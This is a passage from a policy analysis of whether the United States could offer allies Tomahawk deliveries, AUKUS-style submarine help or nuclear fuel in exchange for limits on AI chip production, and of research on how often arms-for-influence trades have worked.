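Japan has received some Tomahawks, although reports have disagreed about this. Koizumi announced on 13 March 2026, less than three weeks before fiscal 2025 ended, that deliveries had begun, and the ministry confirmed it in writing two weeks later. The ministry keeps the number secret, so the first shipment may have been anything from a handful to a large part of the Block IV order.

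The destroyer Chokai went to San Diego for its conversion. Between mid-October 2025 and late March 2026, workers fitted the launch equipment and the US Navy trained the crew (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *護衛艦「ちょうかい」のトマホーク発射能力の獲得について*, 2026). The ship then fired a Tomahawk over the Pacific on 29 July, Japan time, when it was still 28 July on the US Pacific coast (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *護衛艦「ちょうかい」のトマホークミサイル実射試験の実施について*, 2026). Some accounts give the wrong month, including ChinaTechNews.com's *Japan Officially Joins The "Tomahawk Club"* (2026), which dates the test to 29 June. The head of Japan's navy said a few days after the test that it had shown the ship was ready for real missions.

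Other ships will take longer. Japan has budgeted ¥113.6 billion ($694 million) to convert five of its eight destroyers with Aegis, an American air-defence system, to fire Tomahawks, according to Naval News' *Japan Conducts First Tomahawk Live-Fire Aboard JS Chokai* (2026). Work on Haguro and Kirishima began in fiscal 2025, and work on Atago and Myoko was due to begin in fiscal 2026. Later budgets would fund the other three. Two larger Aegis ships should enter service in fiscal 2027 and 2028, but neither will be able to fire Tomahawks at first.

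The pace of these conversions limits the value of faster deliveries. Chokai has 90 launch cells and needs many of them for air-defence missiles. If all 400 Tomahawks arrived tomorrow, most would stay in storage until other ships were ready. Washington could help with dock space, equipment and crew training, none of which would use up missiles. As of March, Japan's navy had not decided whether to send more ships to the United States for conversion or convert them at home.

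### The reported two-year delay

The first sign of trouble came during the war, when people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Washington had told Tokyo deliveries would be disrupted. The South China Morning Post ran Bloomberg's report as *US delays Japan's Tomahawk missile supplies as Iran strikes take priority*. It was unclear whether the final deadline of March 2028 was at risk.

The Financial Times reported on 23 May that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had warned Koizumi by telephone that deliveries could be delayed by up to two years, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. Informs Japan of Tomahawk Missile Delivery Delays*. The two-year figure came from one unnamed person. A two-year delay would push the last deliveries to March 2030.

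Koizumi denied it three days later, saying "No such talks took place" and that the plan for fiscal 2025 to 2027 stood, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Koizumi Denies Delays in Delivery of U.S. Missiles*. The official Japanese summary of his 30 May meeting with Hegseth in Singapore, the Ministry of Defense's *日米防衛相会談について* (2026), does not mention missile deliveries. Japanese procurement officials told Naval News in July that the programme was still on schedule.

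The two accounts of the telephone call cannot both be right, and no public evidence shows which is. The official schedule has clearly not changed, but it is a weak guide to when the missiles will arrive, because most of the delivery period still lies ahead and Japan does not publish how many it has received. Given how many Tomahawks the United States has to replace, some delay seems likely, whatever Hegseth said. Koizumi also left open the possibility of a later change, saying only that the plan had not changed "at this moment", in remarks that Washinmura's *Reports of Tomahawk Missile Delivery Delays; Japan Says Schedule Unchanged* (2026) takes from the broadcaster NHK.

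### Japan's own long-range missiles

Japan intended the Tomahawks as a stopgap. Kihara told reporters in 2023 that Japan's own missiles would take time, so it was buying American ones "in the meantime", according to Breaking Defense. In April of that year, the defense ministry had signed contracts worth nearly ¥380 billion with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to develop and mass-produce several types of long-range missiles.

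The first two, the Type-25 surface-to-ship missile and the Type-25 glide weapon, reached the army on 31 March 2026, the same month as the first announced Tomahawks. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, March 31, 2026* (2026) lists their bases as Camp Kengun in Kumamoto for the missile and Camp Fuji for the glide weapon. The missile is an upgraded Type-12 with a range of about 1,000 kilometres, enough to reach Shanghai or Pyongyang from Kumamoto.

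The table shows each programme's status and how much Japan's Ministry of Defense has asked for in its fiscal 2027 budget request, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026). A plus sign means the ministry will add a further amount later.

| Missile | Launched from | Status | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-25 surface-to-ship missile | Trucks | In service since March 2026 | ¥157.5 billion + |
| Type-25 glide weapon | Trucks | In service since March 2026 | ¥36.1 billion + |
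| Upgraded Type-12, ship version | Destroyers | Planned for fiscal 2027 | ¥56.2 billion |
| Upgraded Type-12, air version | F-2 fighters | Planned for fiscal 2027 | ¥34.5 billion |
| Submarine-launched missile | Submarines | Development planned through 2027 | ¥16.3 billion |
| Hypersonic missile | Trucks | Still in testing | ¥167.3 billion + |
| Tomahawk | Destroyers | One ship ready, deliveries under way | ¥1.1 billion +, to fit ships |

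The ministry wants to spend about ¥468 billion on its own missiles in a single year, nearly three times the price of all 400 Tomahawks. Officials told Naval News that it has no plan to buy more than those 400 Tomahawks.

This domestic supply reduces what Japan would concede in return for American help. As an invented example, suppose a long-range missile is worth ¥600 million to Japan and a Tomahawk costs ¥420 million. With no alternative, Japan would gain ¥180 million from each Tomahawk and might concede up to that much to get one. Now suppose Mitsubishi can supply a comparable missile for ¥450 million, but a year later, and the delay makes it worth ¥50 million less to Japan. Japan would gain ¥100 million by buying from Mitsubishi, so the Tomahawk adds only ¥80 million. For 400 missiles, the most Washington could ask in return falls from ¥72 billion to ¥32 billion (about $195 million). The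 Tomahawk's added value shrinks further whenever the Japanese missile becomes cheaper, better or quicker to arrive.

The Japanese missiles are imperfect substitutes for the Tomahawk. The Type-25 has a shorter range, and the army cannot move its launchers around the Pacific as the navy can move a destroyer. Japan does not publish production figures, and Mitsubishi could run into trouble with several new missiles at once. But in May Koizumi cited the risk of late foreign deliveries to argue that a domestic manufacturing base was indispensable. Each year the Tomahawks are delayed, Japan has more reason to buy from Mitsubishi instead, and Washington will have less to offer in a later negotiation.

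### Whether a restored schedule is a favour or a debt

If all 400 missiles faced a two-year delay, getting them back on schedule would be worth about ¥16 billion ($96 million) to Japan at the 5% discount rate. This is an upper limit because some have already arrived. In the year to March 2025, Tokyo Electron, one of the companies a cap would hurt most, made that much operating profit in just over a week.

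Even that sum depends on the baseline. Restored delivery dates are a gain over the schedule Japan might actually get, but they are worth nothing relative to the signed contract, because Washington would only be doing what it had already agreed to do. The contract promises only best efforts, but Japan would have good reason to feel owed the missiles. It signed in 2024 and accepted an inferior model to get them sooner, and the United States then started a war that used up the supply.

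Koizumi has told the public that there is no delay, so he could hardly defend a limit on chip equipment in exchange for ending one. If the United States could win concessions by ending delays it had caused, every buyer of American weapons would also have to wonder whether the next delay was deliberate, as Taiwan already has reason to do about its held package.

A serious counterargument is that Japan's gain from a deal should be measured against the delayed schedule, even if Tokyo feels it is owed on-time delivery. Only the United States makes Tomahawks, and Japan bought them because they were already in mass production, as the head of its navy explained in the Ministry of Defense's *海幕長定例記者会見要旨* (2026). When production cannot meet demand, the contract does not assure delivery on time, so an early place in the queue is valuable in itself. An American negotiator could honestly say that without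 a deal the missiles will be late, because US forces need them too.

The timing may also matter far more than a 5% discount rate implies. Japan hurried in 2023 largely because it feared a Chinese attack on Taiwan around 2027. Suppose a war would cost Japan one year's economic output, roughly $4 trillion. If having the missiles on time lowered the chance of such a war by a tenth of a percentage point, the two years would be worth $4 billion, about forty times the first estimate and close to Tokyo Electron's annual operating profit.

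Scarcity does make the missiles more valuable, and a Japanese defence planner might well accept the $4 billion figure. But it is less clear that Washington could get that much in return. The extra deterrence depends on having enough converted ships, and Japan's own missiles would provide part of it anyway. A cap would also take time to negotiate, and if the talks ended in 2029, the years Japan feared most would already have passed.

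Washington would do better to offer something the contract does not contain, such as a promise not to divert Japan's remaining missiles to American forces if fighting with Iran resumed. This would deny the US Navy missiles it might need, so Tokyo could not easily dismiss the offer as something Washington already owed. But Tokyo would have to believe that a president at war would keep the promise.

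### More missiles and joint production

An offer of extra Tomahawks would probably fail, since Japan has said it does not want them. That could change soon, because the government is rewriting its 2022 strategy documents and aims to finish by the end of 2026. That is why many items in the budget request, including one for cheap stand-off missiles, have no final amount. Japan plans to develop its own cheap missiles and buy foreign ones in the meantime, much as it did with the Tomahawk. American companies could compete for that order, but so could others, and Japan already buys a Norwegian missile for its F-35 fighters.

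Interceptors are a better prospect because Japan has fewer substitutes for them than it has for the Tomahawk. The same budget request includes the American PAC-3 MSE and the SM-6, a ship-launched missile that can shoot down aircraft and some ballistic missiles. The ministry has also asked for ¥62.6 billion, plus an amount to be set later, to buy an improved version of Japan's own Type-03 air-defence missile. It plans to refit existing Type-03s in stages to deal with ballistic missiles, but that work has no budget figure yet.

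Japan also wants to make more of these weapons itself. Mitsubishi builds the PAC-3 MSE and shares production of the SM-3 Block IIA, which Japan and the United States developed together to destroy ballistic missiles in space. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to speed up work on expanding PAC-3 MSE capacity and raising SM-3 Block IIA output about fourfold, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Wednesday, May 20, 2026* (2026). Ten days later Koizumi proposed "Operation Supercharge" to Hegseth. The initiative would speed up joint development and production of missiles, including the SM-3 Block IIA and the AMRAAM, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, according to the ministry's *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Saturday, May 30, 2026* (2026).

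Japan asked in 2023 to receive Tomahawks earlier, and is now asking for joint production, which it has reasons to value beyond the missiles themselves. The ministry wants new powers to buy arms factories and let companies run them, and to invest in mergers between defence firms. A larger share of American missile work would give those factories steady orders. It would also make Japan less exposed to the next American shortage, which a one-time delivery cannot do. Washington could also offer Japan a role in AUKUS technology projects.

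This offer is weak because the United States needs the extra output too. Koizumi called the supply of guided missiles an urgent issue for both countries, and he could reasonably refuse to make concessions for a factory that would help refill American stocks. Washington could ask for more in return for terms that mainly benefit Japan. It could guarantee Mitsubishi a fixed share of the Boeing seekers whose shortage limits its PAC-3 production, or license Japan to build the seekers itself. It could also agree that a set proportion of each year's interceptors would stay in Japan, even when American forces were short. But Congress would want to know why a Japanese production line should come ahead of Lockheed's.

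## Nuclear-powered submarines and shared technology: AUKUS and South Korea

The United States reportedly refused Cold War requests from Japan and the Netherlands for help with nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). It has since promised such help to Australia and, in 2025, to South Korea. Australia makes no advanced chips, but South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so its submarine deal comes closest to testing what a chip producer would give in return for restricted military technology.

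### How a restricted system differs from a faster delivery

Help with a nuclear-powered submarine gives an ally a weapon it probably could not get otherwise, whereas faster delivery only gets it a weapon sooner. A diesel-electric submarine has to come near the surface to run its engines and recharge its batteries, but a nuclear-powered one does not, and it travels much faster. Only the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and India operate nuclear-powered submarines. An American ally could realistically ask only the first three for help, and Britain needs US permission to pass on the technology it received under a 1958 agreement. Almost all the value of access therefore counts as a gain over the ally's baseline.

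The buyer of a nuclear-powered submarine depends on the supplier for decades. A new Virginia-class boat, the current American attack submarine, lasts 33 years, and a foreign owner would need American parts, upgrades and training throughout. The United States tried to avoid this dependence when it first shared the technology. It gave Britain one complete propulsion plant and limited its help to that first boat, so that the British would learn to build their own. Australia, by contrast, is buying whole nuclear-powered submarines, which the United States has never sold before.

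A submarine sale also places lasting obligations on the supplier, unlike a missile sale, which requires little of Washington after delivery. Washington has to keep providing parts and expertise for the submarine, trust a foreign navy with its secrets, and manage with a smaller fleet until it builds a replacement. An accident on an allied submarine could also lead foreign ports to turn away American ones. This continuing support suits an output cap in one respect, because an ally that gave up chip sales every year would get something back every year. Washington could slow its support if the ally exceeded the cap, but that would weaken a submarine it might need in a war.

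Congress has long disliked trading this technology for favours. Around 1970 its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained that officials kept trying to use naval propulsion as diplomatic "currency" in arrangements of marginal military value. A limit on AI chip production would not directly help the US Navy, so trading submarine technology for one would probably draw the same complaint.

### The submarines Australia expects

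AUKUS has two parts. The UK Government describes Pillar 1 as Australia's acquisition of conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 as joint work on other advanced military technology. Pillar 1 is scheduled to take about thirty years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Up to four American submarines and one British one begin rotating through HMAS Stirling, a base near Perth |
| Fiscal 2032 | The United States sells Australia a first Virginia-class boat |
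| Fiscal 2035 | Second Virginia-class boat |
| Fiscal 2038 | Third Virginia-class boat |
| Late 2030s | Britain receives the first SSN-AUKUS, a new British-Australian design with American technology |
| Early 2040s | Australia receives the first SSN-AUKUS built at home |
| Mid-2050s | Australia operates eight nuclear-powered submarines |

Australia originally planned to buy two used Virginia-class submarines and one new one. In May 2026 the three AUKUS defence ministers welcomed a simpler plan in which all three would be used boats, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. Australia would avoid maintaining two versions, but the third boat would have a shorter service life. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, estimates that a used boat would serve Australia for about 23 years. The third would then retire around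 2061, ten years earlier than a new one, which leaves less room for delays to SSN-AUKUS.

Australia expects to pay up to $250 billion over 30 years under AUKUS, according to the South China Morning Post's *Australia ramps up Aukus funding with US$3.2 billion for nuclear submarine yard* (2026).

### American shipyards and the president's certification

The US Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class submarines a year since 2011, but its two builders have never reached a production rate of two a year, and since 2022 their rate has been 1.1 to 1.2. The Navy says it needs 2.33 a year to meet its own orders, replace the boats it sells to Australia and reduce the backlog. At the recent rate, replacing three boats would take all Virginia-class production for more than two and a half years.

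The US Navy is short of attack submarines even without the sales to Australia. It had 49 at the start of fiscal 2026, against a goal of 66, and expects only 47 in 2030. Government analysts estimate that the sales would keep the American fleet smaller than planned until sometime in the 2040s.

There are signs of improvement. In July 2026 the Navy awarded $76.6 billion in contracts for nine Virginias and five of the larger Columbia-class missile submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). The admiral in charge of submarine building has a plan to reach the Navy's delivery goals by 2031–2032 (Willett, 2026, *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries*).

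Faster repairs could help sooner than new boats. US submarines lost 15,000 operational days to maintenance delays over ten years, according to Peck (2026), *15,000 operational days lost due to US submarine maintenance delays, GAO finds*. That is equivalent to about four submarines sitting idle for the whole decade, more than Australia is due to buy. The Navy has since cut maintenance delays by 40%, according to Gossrow (2026), *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*. Cutting the ten-year average by 40% would return the equivalent of one or two boats to service.

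Under American law, the sale depends on the state of the American fleet. The government must normally notify Congress of large arms sales, and transferring a modern warship of this size requires its own law. Congress passed that law in December 2023 and exempted three submarines from the usual review, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate paper on arms-transfer rules. A fourth or fifth submarine would need another law.

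At least 270 days before each transfer, the president must also send Congress a certification under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*. The president has to certify that:

- the transfer will not degrade US undersea capabilities, fits US foreign policy and national security interests, and advances AUKUS
- the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet both its own needs and the demands of the sale
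- Australia has provided the money and support needed for the extra capacity
- Australia is able to host and operate the boats.

Whoever wins the 2028 presidential election will probably decide whether to sign the first certification. Australia could pay every instalment and still receive no submarine, because a president who thought the sale would weaken the Navy could not honestly sign it.

In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of Pillar 1, and in early December officials announced that the administration supported the project but did not publish the findings. The Congressional Research Service quotes a press report that officials had to rewrite a first version of the review to match President Trump's enthusiasm. The three defence ministers then met in Washington and promised to move "full steam ahead" (Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting*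 (2025)). If the press report is right, the outcome reflected Trump's preference more than the Pentagon's judgement, and he will have left office before the first sale.

### Shared technology and easier licensing

Pillar 2 covers hypersonic missiles, cyber weapons, artificial intelligence, quantum technology and undersea systems. It produced few publicly visible results until May 2026, when the ministers announced its first major project, to develop payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones, with deliveries from 2027.

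Looser trade rules have probably mattered more so far. Since 2024, companies in the three countries have been able to exchange many defence goods without individual American export licences, and in May the ministers promised to shorten the list of excluded technologies. For goods that still need a licence, Congress set a target of 30 days for decisions linked to government agreements and 45 days for the rest. Congress also gave AUKUS purchase requests priority over those of every country except Taiwan and Ukraine.

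Similar terms could appeal to the chip-producing allies. An exemption uses no missiles or shipyard space, and it benefits companies as well as armed forces. Japan is the obvious candidate. In April 2024 the AUKUS governments said they were considering working with Japan on Pillar 2 projects, and they later named South Korea as another possible partner. The ministers' May 2026 statement mentions neither country. Washington could therefore still offer full participation, although Britain and Australia would need to agree, and a new member would have to protect secrets to American standards.

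### What Australia gave in return

Australia promised $3 billion to expand the American submarine industry. It paid $500 million in January 2025, another $500 million in May and $1 billion in December, according to records released by the Australian Submarine Agency (2026). It will pay the remaining $1 billion, adjusted for inflation, over ten years from 2026–27. Australia has also promised about $3 billion to British industry and will pay for the submarines themselves.

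Australia is also giving the United States a better-equipped base. It plans to spend up to A$8 billion at HMAS Stirling and has initially committed A$12 billion to a nearby shipyard and maintenance complex. American submarines could use both. Australia has not promised to fight beside the United States over Taiwan. Defence Minister Richard Marles said in 2023 that it had made no such commitment in exchange for the submarines.

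AUKUS shows that the United States will share its most closely guarded naval technology with an ally that offers money and a useful location. It also shows that an ally will pay billions of dollars at least six years before it receives anything, and that Congress will pass a special law for such a deal, though that took 27 months from the first announcement.

Everything Australia agreed to do under AUKUS adds capacity, and no Australian company has to turn away customers, so the deal cannot show that an ally would restrain one of its own industries to get a submarine. The sums are also small by chip industry standards. In the third quarter of 2026, South Korea's two memory makers earned $3 billion in operating profit from chips about every two days. Australia has not yet received a submarine, so AUKUS also cannot show that Washington keeps such a promise.

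### South Korea's approval and the package around it

South Korea has wanted nuclear-powered submarines for years, mainly to track North Korean submarines that may carry nuclear missiles. When President Lee Jae Myung met Trump in October 2025, he said his government was looking for nuclear fuel, according to Fortune (2025). South Korea was not asking to buy finished submarines because it already designs and builds large conventional ones. Trump announced his approval on social media within a day of the meeting.

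The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) set out the package in November. South Korea would invest $150 billion in shipbuilding and $200 billion in other industries. It would buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030, provide $33 billion in support for US forces in Korea and raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP as soon as possible.

The United States would lower its tariff on South Korean goods from 25%, the rate given in a Reuters report by Kim, to 15%. It approved the building of nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with Seoul on "avenues to source fuel". It also supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing, both of which South Korea has long sought.

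The package covers chips only through tariffs. The United States said it intended to give South Korea tariff terms no worse than those it might later offer any exporter with at least as large a chip trade, which probably means Taiwan. Neither side mentioned a limit on chip production.

### Whether the submarines were a payment

The timing suggests that the approval was part of a deal. *Trump says South Korea will build a nuclear submarine in the U.S* (Shivaram, 2025) reported that the approval followed trade negotiations, and Trump announced it while the two governments were settling the investment terms. Lee had also told Trump about plans to raise military spending and reduce the burden on the United States. South Korea's shipbuilding investment would help an American industry that badly needs the money, much as Australia's payments do.

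But the two governments had announced the trade and investment deal in July, three months before the approval. South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in return for lower tariffs. The total did not rise in October, and Washington eased the terms by capping the amount Seoul had to provide at $20 billion a year. If Lee had been buying submarine approval with investment, Seoul should have ended up paying more than it offered in July.

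The case is stronger for South Korea's military commitments. Its promises on arms purchases, defence spending and support for US forces appeared in the same document as the submarine approval, and the submarines made them easier to justify at home. But South Korea would have spent some of the $25 billion on American aircraft and missiles anyway, because it needed them.

Tariffs were therefore probably the main reason for the deal, with the submarine approval helping to close it. Nobody outside the negotiations can rule out a private understanding, but the South Korean case does not prove that submarines can secure a large economic concession.

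### Fuel, shipyard and law in 2026

Trump said the submarine would be built in the United States, at a Philadelphia yard owned by the South Korean company Hanwha. That yard builds commercial ships and has never handled a reactor. South Korea's national security adviser said in November 2025 that the leaders had assumed the submarine would be built in South Korea, and Seoul has planned on that basis since. The White House fact sheet does not specify where it would be built.

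Formal talks on the whole package began only in June 2026, when an American delegation came to Seoul (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). Officials from both countries agreed the submarines would be an important capability for the alliance, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US agree nuclear subs would serve as key alliance capability* (2026). Later that month, Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned that talk of a South Korean nuclear bomb could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

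On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a basic plan for the programme. Work would start in 2027, the first boat would be launched in the mid-2030s and the navy would have it by the end of that decade. The plan covers only the first boat, whose price is not yet settled, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*.

South Korea still has no fuel for its submarines. Its existing nuclear agreement with the United States covers civilian uses, so it wants a separate one under Section 91 of the US Atomic Energy Act, which allows military nuclear cooperation. A procurement official told Bahk that the two governments had held one vice-ministerial consultation. Frederick Fleitz, a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council, said the leaders' commitments "seemed to have stalled". South Korean analysts expect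 the new Democratic majorities in Congress to scrutinize any transfer of nuclear technology more closely, although the party has taken no position against the submarines.

### What remains to offer for a limit on memory chips

Offering ordinary weapons would give Washington little leverage over South Korea, which is one of the world's larger arms exporters. Poland ordered South Korean tanks, howitzers, light fighters and rocket launchers in 2022, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq have bought the Cheongung-II air-defence system, which has some of the same functions as Patriot. South Korea also builds long-range missiles, and in 2021 it was freed from missile limits it had first accepted in 1979. It still buys American F-35 fighters, ship-launched interceptors and surveillance equipment, but getting them faster would only be a convenience.

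Washington can no longer offer the submarine approval as payment because Seoul already has it, but Seoul still lacks most of what would make the approval useful.

| Possible offer | What South Korea has now | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | A promise to work on finding it | A signed agreement with quantities and dates, covering later boats |
| Technical help | No specific promise | Advice on reactor safety, quieter machinery and crew training |
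| Civil enrichment and reprocessing | American support for a process | Formal consent |
| Defence trade | Ordinary export licences | An exemption like the one for AUKUS |
| Work for its shipyards | A mention of possibly building US vessels in Korea | Firm orders, with the legal waiver that foreign-built warships need |

Fuel is the most valuable item and the hardest to trade for chip limits. Seoul can say that Trump approved the submarines knowing they would need fuel, so asking for chip limits in return would amount to selling the same thing twice. Japan could make a similar argument about its late Tomahawks. But the fact sheet commits the United States to look for fuel for South Korea, not to supply it, and an American negotiator could fairly treat a binding supply agreement as a new offer.

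The value of the submarine fuel, like that of Taiwan's held package, depends on what the ally expects without a deal. In an invented example, suppose South Korea thinks a nuclear submarine force is worth $40 billion more than it costs, and sees a 60% chance of getting fuel on time if it concedes nothing. An agreement that raised the chance to 90% would be worth 30% of $40 billion, or $12 billion. If a cap on high-bandwidth memory cost the two Korean companies only 2% of their chip profits, because they could switch to other memory, they would lose about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so the agreement would offset roughly one year of losses.

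If Seoul put its chance at only 20%, the agreement would be worth $28 billion and cover about two and a half years. A more sceptical Congress lowers South Korea's expectations and so makes a firm promise of fuel more valuable, but it also makes the promise harder for a president to keep.

The type of reactor fuel affects how well the US could enforce the deal. American and British submarine reactors run on highly enriched uranium and never need refuelling, so the supplier cannot use fuel as leverage after delivery. French reactors use low-enriched uranium and need new fuel about every ten years. South Korean officials have spoken of staying below 20% enrichment, which would probably also require refuelling. Washington could then make each new load depend on compliance with the cap on chip production. American consent to South Korean enrichment would partly undo this leverage, because South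 Korea would depend less on American fuel if it could enrich uranium itself.

Offers to the shipbuilders have a different weakness, since American naval orders would benefit Hanwha and HD Hyundai but not Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which would lose chip sales. Seoul would still have to compensate the chip companies or overrule them.

### Objections to sharing the technology

The first worry is that submarine fuel could end up in a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts their nuclear material. Naval fuel is an exception. Article 14 of South Korea's safeguards agreement lets it withdraw material from normal inspection for use in a submarine, once it has agreed an arrangement with the agency. Inspectors cannot easily check a reactor that has a secret design and spends months at sea. Independent estimates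 suggest that one American submarine core contains several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency counts highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a weapon.

Supporters of AUKUS answer that Australia will receive its reactors as sealed units, will never refuel them and has agreed not to enrich uranium. Removing the fuel would wreck the submarine and be hard to hide. This is a good answer for Australia but only a partial one for South Korea, which wants to build its own submarines and enrich uranium for power stations. Fuel enriched to less than 20% cannot be used directly in a weapon, but it would shorten the work of making weapons-grade material. Polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. Seoul has tried to reassure other governments. In September 2026 it told the IAEA that it wanted to begin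 Article 14 talks and restated its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

Critics also fear that each exception will lead to another request. When Canada sought nuclear submarines in 1988, Senator James Exon asked, "what do we say to the next ally who wants it?" Supporters reply that every transfer needs its own agreement, so one approval does not create a right to another. They add that a second allied submarine force would complicate Beijing's planning, because it would have to predict decisions in two capitals. Exon's concern proved justified when the South Korean procurement official named AUKUS as a precedent for Seoul's own agreement. Japan may follow, since its governing parties agreed in October 2025 to pursue submarines with a new form of propulsion and did not rule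 out nuclear power.

If South Korea gets submarine fuel without limiting its memory chip production, Japan will have little reason to accept limits on chip equipment in exchange for the same help. Washington would have to make the fuel conditional on a production limit before it signed with Seoul, and the talks are already under way.

The last objection concerns American shipyards. Congress had put about $9 billion into the submarine industry by June 2025, but the production rate was still only 1.1 Virginias a year. A Navy official told lawmakers that hiring, suppliers and equipment had improved, but that the results had yet to show because submarines take so long to build. Supporters point to the Australian payments, the far larger South Korean investment and the new plan to sell Australia only used boats, which takes some pressure off the production line. The used boats still come out of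 the American fleet, though. South Korea's programme would put little strain on American yards if it built at home, but a submarine built in Philadelphia would need nuclear-qualified welders and suppliers, which the Navy's own builders are short of.

Some critics of AUKUS would rather have the United States keep the submarines and operate more of them from Australia, while Australia spends its money on missiles and drones. Washington could make South Korea a similar offer, with more American submarine patrols near the peninsula in return for a limit on memory chip production. The United States would share no reactor technology, and Congress would have less to object to. But the Navy has few submarines to spare, and a later president could send them elsewhere while South Korea was still limiting production.

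## What earlier trades of weapons for concessions produced

The United States has offered weapons for concessions many times since 1950, but it succeeded in fewer than half of the attempts that researchers have counted. In the 1990s and early 2000s, governments that received more American military aid tended to cooperate less with the United States. Most recipients were much poorer than Taiwan or Japan, however, and did not pay for their weapons. Three trades, with South Korea, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), are better guides to what makes such a bargain last.

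### How often weapons have bought influence

*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) covers 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms to change another government's behaviour. It codes each attempt as a success or a failure, then tests 16 factors that might explain the result, including the recipient's type of government and its reliance on American weapons. The test uses logit analysis, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of success.

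Eighty attempts, or 42%, succeeded. Success was more likely when Washington used promises or rewards, when it wanted to change the recipient's foreign policy, when the recipient had a civilian government, and when the United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms. Attempts also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was greater.

Threats have a poor record elsewhere too. According to the Cato Institute, the Reagan administration began tracking votes at the United Nations in 1986 and, in about 20 cases, cut aid to governments that voted against it too often. A later analysis found no link between the cuts and how those governments voted.

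An offer of weapons for a cap on AI chip output would have several of the features Sislin found favourable. It is a promise, all four chip producers have civilian governments, and Taiwan and Japan buy most of their imported weapons from the United States. But a cap would change an ally's industrial policy at least as much as its foreign policy, and American power has declined since the 1950s. Eighty successes are also few for testing 16 factors, so some of these patterns could be due to chance.

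The Cato Institute, which wants far fewer arms sales, thinks even 42% overstates the success rate. It counts 30 of the 80 successes as plain purchases: 20 bought access to military bases, five bought raw materials and five encouraged the recipient to order more American weapons. Without them, 50 of 161 attempts succeeded, or 31%. This adjustment is too harsh, because it removes the successful purchases but keeps any failed attempts to buy the same things. It also removes the cases most like a chip cap, which would itself be a purchase. The comparison with bases is limited, though, because a host government gives up some land and gains American protection, while a cap would take income from the country's largest companies.

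The Cato Institute's other criticism is that Sislin looked only at immediate results, so a government that complied and later changed its mind may still count as a success. This criticism matters more here because a cap on chip production that lasted one year would be nearly worthless.

It is also unclear whether recipients cooperate more when they receive more capable arms. Sadykova tested this in a 2016 master's thesis, *Do Arms Have Influence?*, and found support for it for aircraft, particularly transport aircraft, but not for every kind of weapon.

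### More aid and less cooperation

Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, measured cooperation with events data, which score governments' recorded dealings with each other by how friendly or hostile they are. The data cover 1990 to 2004. Sullivan and colleagues controlled for how similar each government's preferences already were to Washington's, and compared three models:

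- Under "arms for influence", a government cooperates more as it receives more aid.
- Under "lonely superpower", dependence leads to defiance, because no government wants to look like an American puppet.
- Under "reverse leverage", the amount of aid reflects how much the United States needs the recipient, which can therefore ignore American wishes.

The evidence mostly fitted reverse leverage. With limited exceptions, more military aid was associated with less cooperation, and recipients cooperated less than governments that received none. Sullivan's summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, adds that aid was less likely to win cooperation from formal allies, a group that includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Washington also often gave more to governments that had become less cooperative and less to those that had cooperated.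 A chip-producing ally might conclude from these results that it would get more by holding out than by agreeing.

The pattern does not prove that aid causes defiance, because Washington may send more aid to governments that are both important and difficult. Sullivan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of aid on cooperation from the effect of cooperation on aid by estimating both together. They also used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates which countries receive aid and then corrects the main result for that selection. Such corrections rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

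*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Brekhov, 2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution) models military aid as an unwritten agreement between two governments that deal with each other indefinitely. In this model, the aid works partly as insurance because it steadies the recipient's income.

In a hypothetical example, a recipient gets $1 billion in a good year and spends $3 billion on a counterterrorism campaign that the donor wants. In a bad year it gets $3 billion and can afford to spend only $1 billion. Over the two years the donor has paid $4 billion for $4 billion of effort that the recipient would not otherwise have made, but a statistician would find that aid reduces cooperation, because effort was lower when aid was higher. In Brekhov's model, an efficient agreement even lets the recipient divert some aid to its own purposes. The paper illustrates this with American aid to Pakistan and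 Yemen after 2001.

The insurance explanation does not describe the chip-producing allies, because they don't need US support to steady their budgets. But it is a good reason not to treat the negative correlation as proof that the aid bought nothing.

### What a success rate leaves out

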